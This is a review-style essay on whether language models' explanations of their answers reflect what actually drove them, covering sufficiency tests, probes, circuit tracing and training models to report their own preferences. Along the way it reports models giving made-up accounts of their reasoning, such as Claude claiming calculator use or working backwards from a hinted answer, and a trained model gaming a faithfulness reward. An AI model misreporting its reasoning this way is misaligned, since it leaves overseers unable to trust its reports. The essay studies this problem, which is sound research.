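An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out most of what a reader needs. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) sets a stricter standard, sufficiency. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output, so that other inputs with the same explanation should lead to the same output.

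In their test, a model answers a question and explains the answer. The researchers then show the model only the explanation and ask it to write other inputs that the explanation could fit. The model answers those new inputs, and the researchers compare its answers with the original one. For example, a model that reads "the rating is 80, chiefly because both are mammals" might propose a dolphin and a cow. If it then rates that pair at 35, the explanation was not sufficient, because it fits two pairs with very different ratings.

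The result depends on which inputs count as alternatives. If the researcher compares only sea mammals, "both are mammals" might always go with a rating near 80, so the explanation would look sufficient, but it wouldn't if land mammals were included. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the choice of alternatives can change the result whenever inputs that share an explanation don't all produce the same output. For this reason, they let the model write the alternatives, so that its own output determines which inputs its explanation is tested on.

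This should favour the model, but Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were still generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

These findings don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues. An explanation that removes a third of a reader's mistakes is informative, even though two-thirds remain. Sufficiency is also a demanding standard for a sentence or two about a similarity rating, because no short explanation could separate every pair a model rates at 80 from every pair it rates at 75. A researcher could reasonably require only that the proposed pairs receive ratings within, say, ten points of the original.

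*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies the idea to single factors. A factor is sufficient to the extent that the model's output stays the same when researchers keep it and remove the other information they can change. It is necessary to the extent that removing it changes the output. Models named their top three factors from a fixed list, but their rankings agreed only partly with the measured effects, and the three they named were not reliably the strongest on either measure.

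### What good predictions say about faithfulness

Even if faithful explanations help readers predict a model, it doesn't follow that an explanation that helps is faithful.

An outsider can write a useful explanation without knowing what happens inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate why Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The explanation that the names led to the error lets a reader predict when it will occur, and correctly identifies something that affected the output. But the agent worked this out entirely from experiments, and the researchers don't present it as an account of Gemma's internal computation. If Gemma had written the same explanation, its predictive success would be no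 better evidence of the internal steps.

An explanation can also predict well while naming the wrong factor, if that factor usually occurs with the right one. If a model's ratings depend on body shape but its explanations cite living in the sea, a reader will still predict the ratings for sharks and tuna well. Only an animal like a crab, which lives in the sea but has a different shape, would reveal the mistake. Good predictions therefore support an explanation more strongly when the test includes cases where rival explanations would predict something else.

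Faithful explanations can also fail the test. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option "arbitrarily" because the instructions required a choice. This may be true, but it gives a reader no way to predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't judge such an explanation, and that they would need repeated answers to see whether the choice was arbitrary.

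Average accuracy also doesn't show how far a reader can trust a single explanation. An increase from 0.70 to 0.79 could mean that explanations corrected nine mistakes per 100 guesses and caused none, or that they corrected 24 and caused 15. The normalized gain is 0.30 either way, but in the second case, explanations that changed a reader's mind would be wrong 15 times out of 39. Researchers should therefore report how many predictions the explanations corrected and how many they made wrong.

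### Predicting similarity ratings

None of these studies asked readers to predict similarity ratings, but their method needs only small changes to test this. A researcher asks a model to rate one pair, such as a dolphin and a sea lion, and explain the rating. In separate conversations, the same model rates several related pairs, with enough repeats to give stable averages. A predictor then sees the first pair and its rating, with or without the explanation, and estimates the other ratings.

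Ratings are rarely exactly right, so the researcher would measure the size of the errors instead of accuracy. The normalized gain is the share of mistakes that explanations remove, and the equivalent here is the share of the total error that they remove:

gain = 1 − (total error with explanations ÷ total error without)

The table uses the invented ratings from before and compares two possible explanations of the 80.

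| Dolphin compared with | Actual rating | Estimate without explanation | After "both are mammals" | After "both live in the sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 35 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| Shark | 65 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Sparrow | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total error | | 25 | 45 | 10 |

The explanation about mammals has a gain of 1 − 45 ÷ 25 = −0.8, so it makes the estimates much worse. The one about the sea has a gain of 1 − 10 ÷ 25 = 0.6. The sparrow contributes nothing because the predictor gets it right every time, and a study of mostly such easy pairs would be unlikely to detect a useful explanation. Pairs like the cow and the shark are more informative because different explanations lead to different predictions about them.

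Estimating a number also requires the predictor to guess how the model uses the scale. It may be simpler to ask the predictor which of two new pairs the model rated higher. The researcher can then leave out any two pairs whose ranking changes when the question is repeated or reworded, and use accuracy and the original formula for the rest.

Some explanations will reveal the answer, as in "far more alike than a dolphin and a cow". The researcher could analyse these separately, as Hase and colleagues did. As a control, the predictor should also read another model's explanation for a similar rating of the same pair. Two models will often both write that dolphins and sea lions are mammals. If the other model's explanation improves predictions just as much, the improvement is no evidence that the first model has described its own judgement in particular.

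For a stricter comparison, another predictor could read ten of the model's other ratings and no explanation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) has a suitable design, although it uses choices between two options described by four attributes each. Its benchmark has 400 problems for training and 100 for testing, so researchers can test what an observer learns from past choices on choices it hasn't seen. If a reader predicts better from ten ratings of animals than from the explanation, a researcher who wants to know what the model takes into account would do better to collect more ratings.

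A small study could detect the 30 per cent gain that Mayne and colleagues often found, but probably not the advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's. That advantage was about one extra correct guess in 100, measured with 7,000 pairs of questions for each model.

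## Comparisons of explanations with the model's internal computation

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a simple case of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

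The researchers traced the computation behind the 95 and found that Claude had followed two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, and neither carried a 1.

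The explanation is partly right, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but the rest describes how people add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn its own method for doing the sums.

This explanation would probably pass tests that use only inputs and outputs. A reader who believed it would correctly predict Claude's answer to any sum that Claude gets right, and changing the 36 to 37 would change the answer as it would under the school method. The researchers had to look inside the model to find the error.

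### What researchers can measure

The simplest internal measurement is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. These probabilities show how strongly the model favoured, for example, a similarity rating of 80 over 75, but not why.

A researcher who knows what to look for can learn more from activations by using a probe, a small classifier that detects a particular piece of information in them. To build a probe for "mammal", a researcher could record the activations while a model reads the names of many mammals and many other animals, average each group, and subtract the other animals' average from the mammals' average. In a toy model with only two activations, if mammals average (3, 1) and other animals (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the first activation distinguishes the groups. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but the calculation is the same.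 Researchers call this difference a direction, and the further an animal's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe labels the animal a mammal.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to intervene, for example by subtracting the mammal direction from the activations while the model rates a dolphin and a sea lion. If the rating falls, the information probably helped to raise it.

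This is especially useful for similarity ratings, because a researcher may be able to suppress the model's internal representation of a fact that the question doesn't state.

### What tracing can and cannot establish

The addition study combined these ideas in a method that maps the steps behind a single answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers train a "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original model using components that are easier to interpret, called features. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it, then map which features strengthened which others in producing the answer.

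The map describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by altering the corresponding activations in Claude itself. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the map showed an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer.

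Tracing can also support an explanation. Claude was given the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and had to choose another symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that her condition suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem instead. The explanation had therefore named something that affected the choice.

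Tracing is much weaker evidence that a step did not occur than that one did. In one chain of thought, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed one. For the same reason, the trace of 36 + 59 is better evidence that Claude used the two paths than that it did not also use anything like the school method.

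The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. Even those accounts cover a small fraction of the computation. According to Anthropic, understanding one takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. The addition example therefore shows that a sensible explanation can misdescribe the computation, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

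A model could settle on a rating and then choose reasons that lead to it, even when researchers ask for the explanation before the rating. In one traced example, Claude worked backwards in a similar way on an arithmetic problem. It had to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 internally and reported 0.8 as the cosine.

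### NeuroFaith

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison so that it could be applied to many explanations. They tested Gemma 2 in three sizes and Mistral 7B, all small or medium-sized open models from 2024. The models answered factual questions or classified texts by topic, and gave post-hoc explanations.

The factual questions required two steps. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first recall Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. The procedure checks whether the explanation names the intermediate step that the model represented:

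1. Another model, Qwen3 32B, reads the explanation and extracts the intermediate step, such as "Ingmar Bergman".
2. The software takes the activations from the point where the model has just read the film's title, and inserts them into a separate prompt designed to make the model put their content into words.
3. The explanation counts as faithful if the extracted name appears in at least one of the resulting descriptions.

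This shows only that the name was present in the activations. For the choices of topic, Bhan and colleagues also tested whether the cited concepts affected the answer. They calculated a direction for each concept, such as "business", by the subtraction described above. They then removed it from the activations in increasing amounts and recorded how the probability of the chosen topic changed. The score is the share of cited concepts with a reliable effect, so an explanation that cites four concepts, three of which matter, scores 75 per cent. (As printed, the formula counts concepts whose removal makes the chosen topic more likely, which is presumably a slip in the sign.)

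The table gives the average scores for explanations of correct answers.

| Model | Two-step questions | News topics | Types of legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Larger Gemma models did better on the two-step questions, but not on the other tasks. Bhan and colleagues conclude that correct answers tend to have more faithful explanations. This holds in most of their comparisons, but not for the smallest Gemma model on the two-step questions, where explanations of wrong answers scored 57.6 per cent.

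The first column probably understates faithfulness. Even when a model answered correctly, the procedure found the correct intermediate step in the activations only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. The models may have taken a shortcut from the film to the country, as Bhan and colleagues suggest. Or the step may have been present in a form the software failed to put into words, in which case a faithful explanation would count as unfaithful.

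The scores for topics could be too high, because leaving out an important concept does not lower an explanation's score. The scores also need a comparison with the effect of removing concepts that the explanation did not cite. If removing almost any concept changed the probability of the topic, nearly every explanation would score well.

Bhan and colleagues also tried to correct unfaithful explanations by adding to the model's activations a direction associated with faithful ones. In one case, Gemma had answered a two-step question correctly but named the linguist Morris Halle in its explanation, while its activations indicated Noam Chomsky. After the intervention, the new explanation named Chomsky. Across the three Gemma models, the method made about 9 to 11 per cent of the unfaithful explanations faithful by the same measure.

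### Stated judgements and a model's own probabilities

For judgements about grammar, researchers can compare what a model states with a direct measurement of its preferences. For example, they can ask a model whether "the dogs bark" or "the dogs barks" is better English, then calculate how likely the model is to produce each sentence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used both methods on 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with about a thousand pairs of sentences and eight wordings of the question. The models chose between two answers, and the researchers did not ask them for explanations.

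Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they often differed on which pairs were difficult. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities better than another model's. Some advantage would be unsurprising even without privileged access, because other models differ from it. They therefore included near-twins, copies of one model trained from different random starting points. If a model had privileged access, its judgements should match its own probabilities better than its twin's. They found no such advantage, and a second experiment on predicting words led to the same conclusion.

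This is a stricter test of privileged access than swapping explanations between models from different companies, because a twin shares nearly everything except the model's internal state. But the test does not show that the stated judgements were wrong. A model that answers a question about grammar may use knowledge that it uses little when producing ordinary sentences. The models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when they answered the question than when the researchers compared probabilities.

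A researcher could ask a model to rate the similarity of pairs such as "dolphin" and "sea lion", and find that the distance between the model's activations for the two terms predicts the ratings poorly. This would show that the ratings also depend on something else. It would not make them false, since nobody has shown that a similarity rating ought to report the distance between activations.

### Whether a number measures what it names

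A model's rating of its own state can depend on something inside the model without measuring that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight open models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemma 3 27B, rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were from 0 to 9. They asked for the ratings after every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations per model. They then compared each rating with a probe for the same state. To build the probe for happiness, for example, they instructed the model to act happy or sad and took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions.

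The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from before the question. On average, the scores for happiness, interest and focus fell over a conversation while the ratings rose. Among the combinations of model and state with a reliable positive association, probe scores from before the question accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, and scores from just after it accounted for 13.6 per cent.

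Asking the question also changed the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in an ordinary reply. But a question about the length of the last reply changed it just as much. Any such question may alter the state, as Martorell and Bianchi conclude, or the probe may pick up something other than happiness at that point in the text.

The models seemed to use the information that the probes detected. Adding or subtracting a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. However, the rating was most closely associated with its own probe, of the four probes, in only nine combinations, and larger models did no better. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the happiness rating had an association of 0.10 with the happiness probe and 0.77 with the interest probe.

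The change caused by the question matters less for similarity, because nothing requires a model to compare a dolphin with a sea lion until someone asks. The lack of specificity matters more, because a model's similarity ratings and its ratings of how often two animals appear in the same story might both rise with a probe for shared habitat. A researcher should therefore check that an intervention affects similarity ratings more than ratings of something else.

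### Accurate reports and reports with the right cause

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly for the wrong reason. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from grounding. In the paper's usage, a self-description is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process behind the behaviour also produces the description. Suppose two models correctly report that habitat matters most in their similarity ratings of animals. One report may draw on the information that determines the ratings, while the other repeats a common opinion about animals.

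The researchers gave Qwen3 32B random preferences so that it could not describe them by repeating common opinions. They trained it to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example between washing machines for Gregor Samsa. The choices followed hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They did not train it on these ratings.

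Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each trained on one new character. One model in each pair started from the early version and gave inaccurate reports, while the other started from the later version and gave accurate ones. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical.

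They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the full effect. In these models, more accurate reporting was associated with more sharing of parts between the two tasks, which is direct evidence on Parcalabescu and Frank's worry that an answer and its explanation may not use the same parts of the network.

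The method can't yet identify a grounded report in a single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator". All the accurate reporters also started from the later version, so the extra training may explain some of the difference between the groups.

Familiar animals would make the problem harder. Before any training on the characters, all but the smallest Qwen3 model described their choices better than chance, presumably because common sense informed both the choices and the reports. Common sense could likewise inform both a model's ratings of animals and its explanations, making the explanations accurate without either output depending on the other.

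### Imperfect probes and partial circuits

When an explanation disagrees with a probe or a trace, the probe or trace may be wrong. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of methods for studying models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a probe may detect something that tends to accompany the concept it is meant to detect, or information that the model never uses. A sufficiently complex probe can also find patterns in noise. They recommend using simple probes and, as a control, training the same kind of probe on random labels.

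Interventions provide stronger evidence, but removing "mammal" from the activations may leave some of the information behind or damage related concepts such as fur. Even if the rating stays the same, the model may have used the information, because it can store the same fact in several places. Inserting activations into a new prompt to put them into words, as NeuroFaith does, can also distort them.

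Traced circuits are incomplete too. According to the review, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour being traced. An explanation could therefore cite a real influence that the circuit leaves out.

If suppressing a concept changes the answer in the expected way, and suppressing random directions of the same size does not, the concept very probably mattered. Failing to find a concept is much weaker evidence that it played no part. Internal methods are therefore better at confirming a stated reason than at refuting one, unless they also reveal what influenced the answer instead, as in the addition example.

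Barez and colleagues recommend treating a model's account of itself as a hypothesis and testing it with interventions, other internal methods and reworded questions. They also cite a study in which AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's responses to changed inputs no better than agents with only transcripts. A researcher who only wants to predict ratings may not need to look inside the model.

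### Using these methods on similarity ratings

None of the studies in this section applied its method to explanations of similarity ratings. Linhardt and colleagues did compare activations with people's judgements of similarity in meaning, but those judgements were choices between words rather than ratings.

A researcher could test the explanation "chiefly because both are mammals" in an open model by adapting the method of the preeclampsia experiment. They would first calculate directions for "mammal" and "lives in the sea". The mammals used would need to include as many sea animals as the non-mammals do, or the mammal direction would partly represent habitat. The researcher would then remove each direction while the model rates the dolphin and the sea lion. The ratings in this example are invented.

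| Direction removed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Random, of the same size | 78 |
| Mammal | 74 |
| Lives in the sea | 58 |

Removing habitat lowers the rating by 22 points and removing class lowers it by 6, so the explanation seems to name the wrong main factor. Before concluding this, the researcher should train new probes to check that both removals worked equally well. If half of the information about mammals remained, the 6 points would understate the influence of class.

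The researcher could also ask for a new explanation after each removal, keeping the rating in the text at 80 so that a lower number doesn't influence the wording. If removing "mammal" lowers the rating and the model stops citing mammals, the rating and the explanation probably draw on some of the same information. If the model cites mammals as often as before, it may be producing that phrase through a different computation.

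All of this requires an open model, and the results may not apply to commercial ones.

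## Studies that train models to explain themselves

Nobody knows for certain what produced an ordinary model's similarity rating, so researchers can only check its explanation against indirect evidence. They can instead train a model to judge in a way they have chosen, then check whether it describes that method correctly. They can also reward a model for explanations that pass a test, then see whether it explains itself better in situations the training did not cover.

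### Teaching a model known preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, much as Atkinson and colleagues later did with Qwen. For example, Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

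Suppose, using invented numbers, that Macbeth's weights include 60 for ceiling height and −20 for floor area. One flat scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.2 for floor area, while another scores 0.3 and 0.8.

First flat: (60 × 0.9) − (20 × 0.2) = 50

Second flat: (60 × 0.3) − (20 × 0.8) = 2

Macbeth chooses the first flat. The models were given 50 such choices for each character but never the weights, which were random and so could not be guessed from common sense.

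The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice but report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. This prevented the models from working out their weights from choices they had just written down. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the learned weights.

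| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

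Training on accurate reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, because researchers mostly want explanations of judgements that they did not train into the model. But some of the gain may come from learning to use the scale. For example, a model that strongly avoids noise might report a weight of 80 instead of −80, giving the strength of the preference but not its direction. Examples of accurate reports could correct this error without teaching the model anything about its preferences.

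Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might also have made the models tend to state the matching weights, without their reports drawing on the process that makes the choices.

This design would suit similarity ratings well. A researcher could teach a model that, for one character, a shared habitat adds 50 points to a rating and a shared class adds 20. If a check confirmed that the model had learned these weights, "chiefly because both are mammals" would be a false explanation of that character's rating of a dolphin and a sea lion. However, the models in this study gave numbers for a whole type of choice. A free-text explanation concerns one judgement, and the model must choose which factors to mention, so good results with numbers might not carry over.

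### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a property of their own answer without giving the answer. For instance, a model might see the start of a number sequence and have to say whether the next number it would give is even or odd. The researchers used about 30,000 training examples and tested the models on new sets of questions. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

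To test for privileged access, researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When the researchers trained a model to behave differently, its predictions followed the new behaviour without further training in prediction. The method failed with longer outputs, such as stories, and did not improve performance on related tests of self-knowledge.

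GPT-4o may have had difficulty learning Llama's behaviour simply because the two models differ. Song and colleagues addressed this problem by using nearly identical models.

Even if the advantage is real, it is in predicting answers, not in knowing the reasons for them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its answer by starting to compute it internally and then reporting one property of the result. A model could predict in this way that it would rate a dolphin and a sea lion at 80 without knowing why. But if it could also predict its ratings for the cow and the shark, it would have enough information to notice that habitat mattered more than class.

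### Describing internal computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what kind of text activates a given internal feature, how replacing some of the activations would change an output, and how removing a hint such as "Hint: A" from the question would change an answer. They obtained the correct descriptions by running these tests on the model.

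The table shows how often descriptions of Qwen3 8B were exactly right.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen3 8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| The hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Qwen described itself better than Llama did in both tasks. The results for features are harder to interpret, because a closely related model described Llama 3.1 8B's features just as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. Li and colleagues infer that a model explains another well when their activations are similar.

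In two of the three tasks, the researchers also inserted the relevant activations into whichever model was doing the explaining, so both models had the same information and one was better at reading it. The hint task is more relevant to privileged access because the explaining model received only text. It is also the closest of the three to an ordinary explanation, although the model only has to say what would happen without a detail that the researchers have already pointed out.

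### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026) used a test of faithfulness as a training reward. The researchers added a detail to a multiple-choice question, either a random word or a sentence such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned a detail that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 16 explanations at a time, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Half of the details had changed the answer, so a model couldn't do well by always mentioning the detail or never mentioning it.

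The table gives the phi coefficient, the correlation between influence and mention, before and after training on the same kind of detail.

| Added detail | Model | Familiar kinds of question | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Suggested answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
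| Suggested answer | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar questions were large. Hardly any of the gain carried over to new kinds of question for random words, but much more did for suggested answers. This may be because the suggestions were always wrong, so a model that gave the suggested answer had probably followed the suggestion. A model could therefore score well by mentioning the suggestion whenever its answer agreed with it, a rule any reader could apply without knowing how the model worked.

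There was little transfer between the two kinds of detail. After training on suggested answers, Llama scored 0.18 on random words, compared with 0.05 before, but Qwen did not improve. Training on random words barely helped either model with suggested answers. (The text of the paper describes Llama's transfer the other way round, but its table of results gives this direction.)

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer a direct question about whether an added detail had changed their decision. For random words, Qwen's answers correlated with the truth at 0.55. But these models still tended not to mention the influential details in their explanations. A model may therefore omit an influence from its explanation even if it can detect that influence when asked directly.

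The researchers looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the added detail, but they did not copy more of the question. More worryingly, one published explanation received full marks even though it contradicted the answer. In the question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the task is to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options changed the answer to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model explained this answer by saying that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate, or "organized in a tutorially fashion". The explanation received full marks because it contained the inserted word, although it didn't say how the word affected the answer.

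### Training on feature attributions

Researchers can also use feature attributions to decide what a good explanation should contain. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this with two 2023 models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's classification fell. They then based the training examples on the word with the largest effect, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early".

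The study used one-word versions of the three styles that Madsen, Chandar and Reddy had tested: naming the most important word, blanking it out, and changing the text to alter the classification. The table shows how often the 13B model's explanations of its sentiment judgements passed, meaning that the corresponding edit changed the classification.

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
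| Naming the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blanking it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Changing the text | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The scores for naming a word look low even after training, but the training examples passed only 30.4 per cent of the time. Removing one word often isn't enough to change a classification. Training also raised scores in most other combinations of model, task and style, though a few fell.

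Models trained only to name influential words also got better at explaining their sentiment judgements by blanking out words or changing the text, because finding the influential word helps with all three styles. Only the gains from naming words reliably carried over to other tasks. After training on sentiment, the 13B model improved by 7.2 percentage points at explaining judgements about whether one sentence followed from another, and by 4.4 points at explaining those about news topics.

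Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned tricks that suited the test. The explanations used different words in different tasks, such as "not" and "hate" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. The models therefore weren't relying on a fixed list of words, but they may have relied on a general sense of which words would matter to most readers. The researchers could have tested for this by checking whether the words a model named affected another model just as much. None of the three styles is an explanation in ordinary sentences.

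Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, built a large benchmark that records how much each part of a question contributed to an answer and to several written explanations of it. An earlier version, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), describes how the researchers sampled several explanations of each answer and scored how closely the contributions to each explanation matched the contributions to the answer. They then trained the model to prefer the explanations that matched better.

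This preference training brought the contributions closer together without reducing accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. Ordinary training on the same data, in which a model only imitates examples, did not produce comparable gains. The difference may come from training on worse explanations alongside better ones.

However, a closer match doesn't guarantee that an explanation gives the right reason. Like CC-SHAP, this measure might not distinguish "both are mammals" from "both live in the sea". Preference training would then have no basis for choosing the one that correctly explained the rating.

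### Training on experiments with ordinary conversations

Most of these studies planted a detail or a preference. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users' messages, as in the case of Gemma and the random-number function. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flagged a behaviour, edited the user's message in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, a user asked Qwen3 8B to pick two shows from a list of 14. Qwen picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But when the agent moved the show from the start of the list to the end, Qwen picked it in only four of 30 replies. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, Qwen gave a plausible reason for its choice but didn't mention position.

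The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, so small measurement errors were unlikely to affect the labels. The labels also did not depend on the agent's explanation being right. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had thought each edit worth trying. For the test set, the researchers removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when another agent repeated the edit.

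They trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B to say whether such claims about their own replies were true. Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims about a different kind of conversation. Their performance came close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider.

The training also improved accuracy on questions about planted hints, which it had not included. The models saw one of their own answers that agreed with a hint, and had to say whether the answer would change without it. Every answer agreed with its hint, so always blaming the hint when the two agreed would not help. When the hint was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal story, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 50 per cent to over 85. With hints in exam questions, it rose from 50 to 65 per cent. Qwen3.5 397B improved less on the opinions, from 50 to about 56 per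 cent, but rose from 59 to 72 per cent on the exam questions.

Training the models to write explanations worked less well. Before training, Qwen3 8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 1 per cent of cases, whether or not the opinion had changed the answer. Afterwards it did so in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82 per cent of cases where it hadn't. The model had mostly learned to cite the opinion regardless of its effect, which a test that counted only omissions would record as a large improvement. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, with rates of 61 and 31 per cent.

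On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones by confidently describing effects that did not occur. Mayne and colleagues had a much more favourable result, finding that untrained models' explanations helped predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues mainly asked models to classify structured records rather than explain odd behaviour in open-ended replies.

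### Why the tests of privileged access disagree

Karvonen and colleagues also repeated Binder's comparison between a model trained on its own behaviour and another model trained on the same data. They used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 23,944 examples in each case. When either model was the target, the other predicted its behaviour as well as the target itself did. Yet Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same two models.

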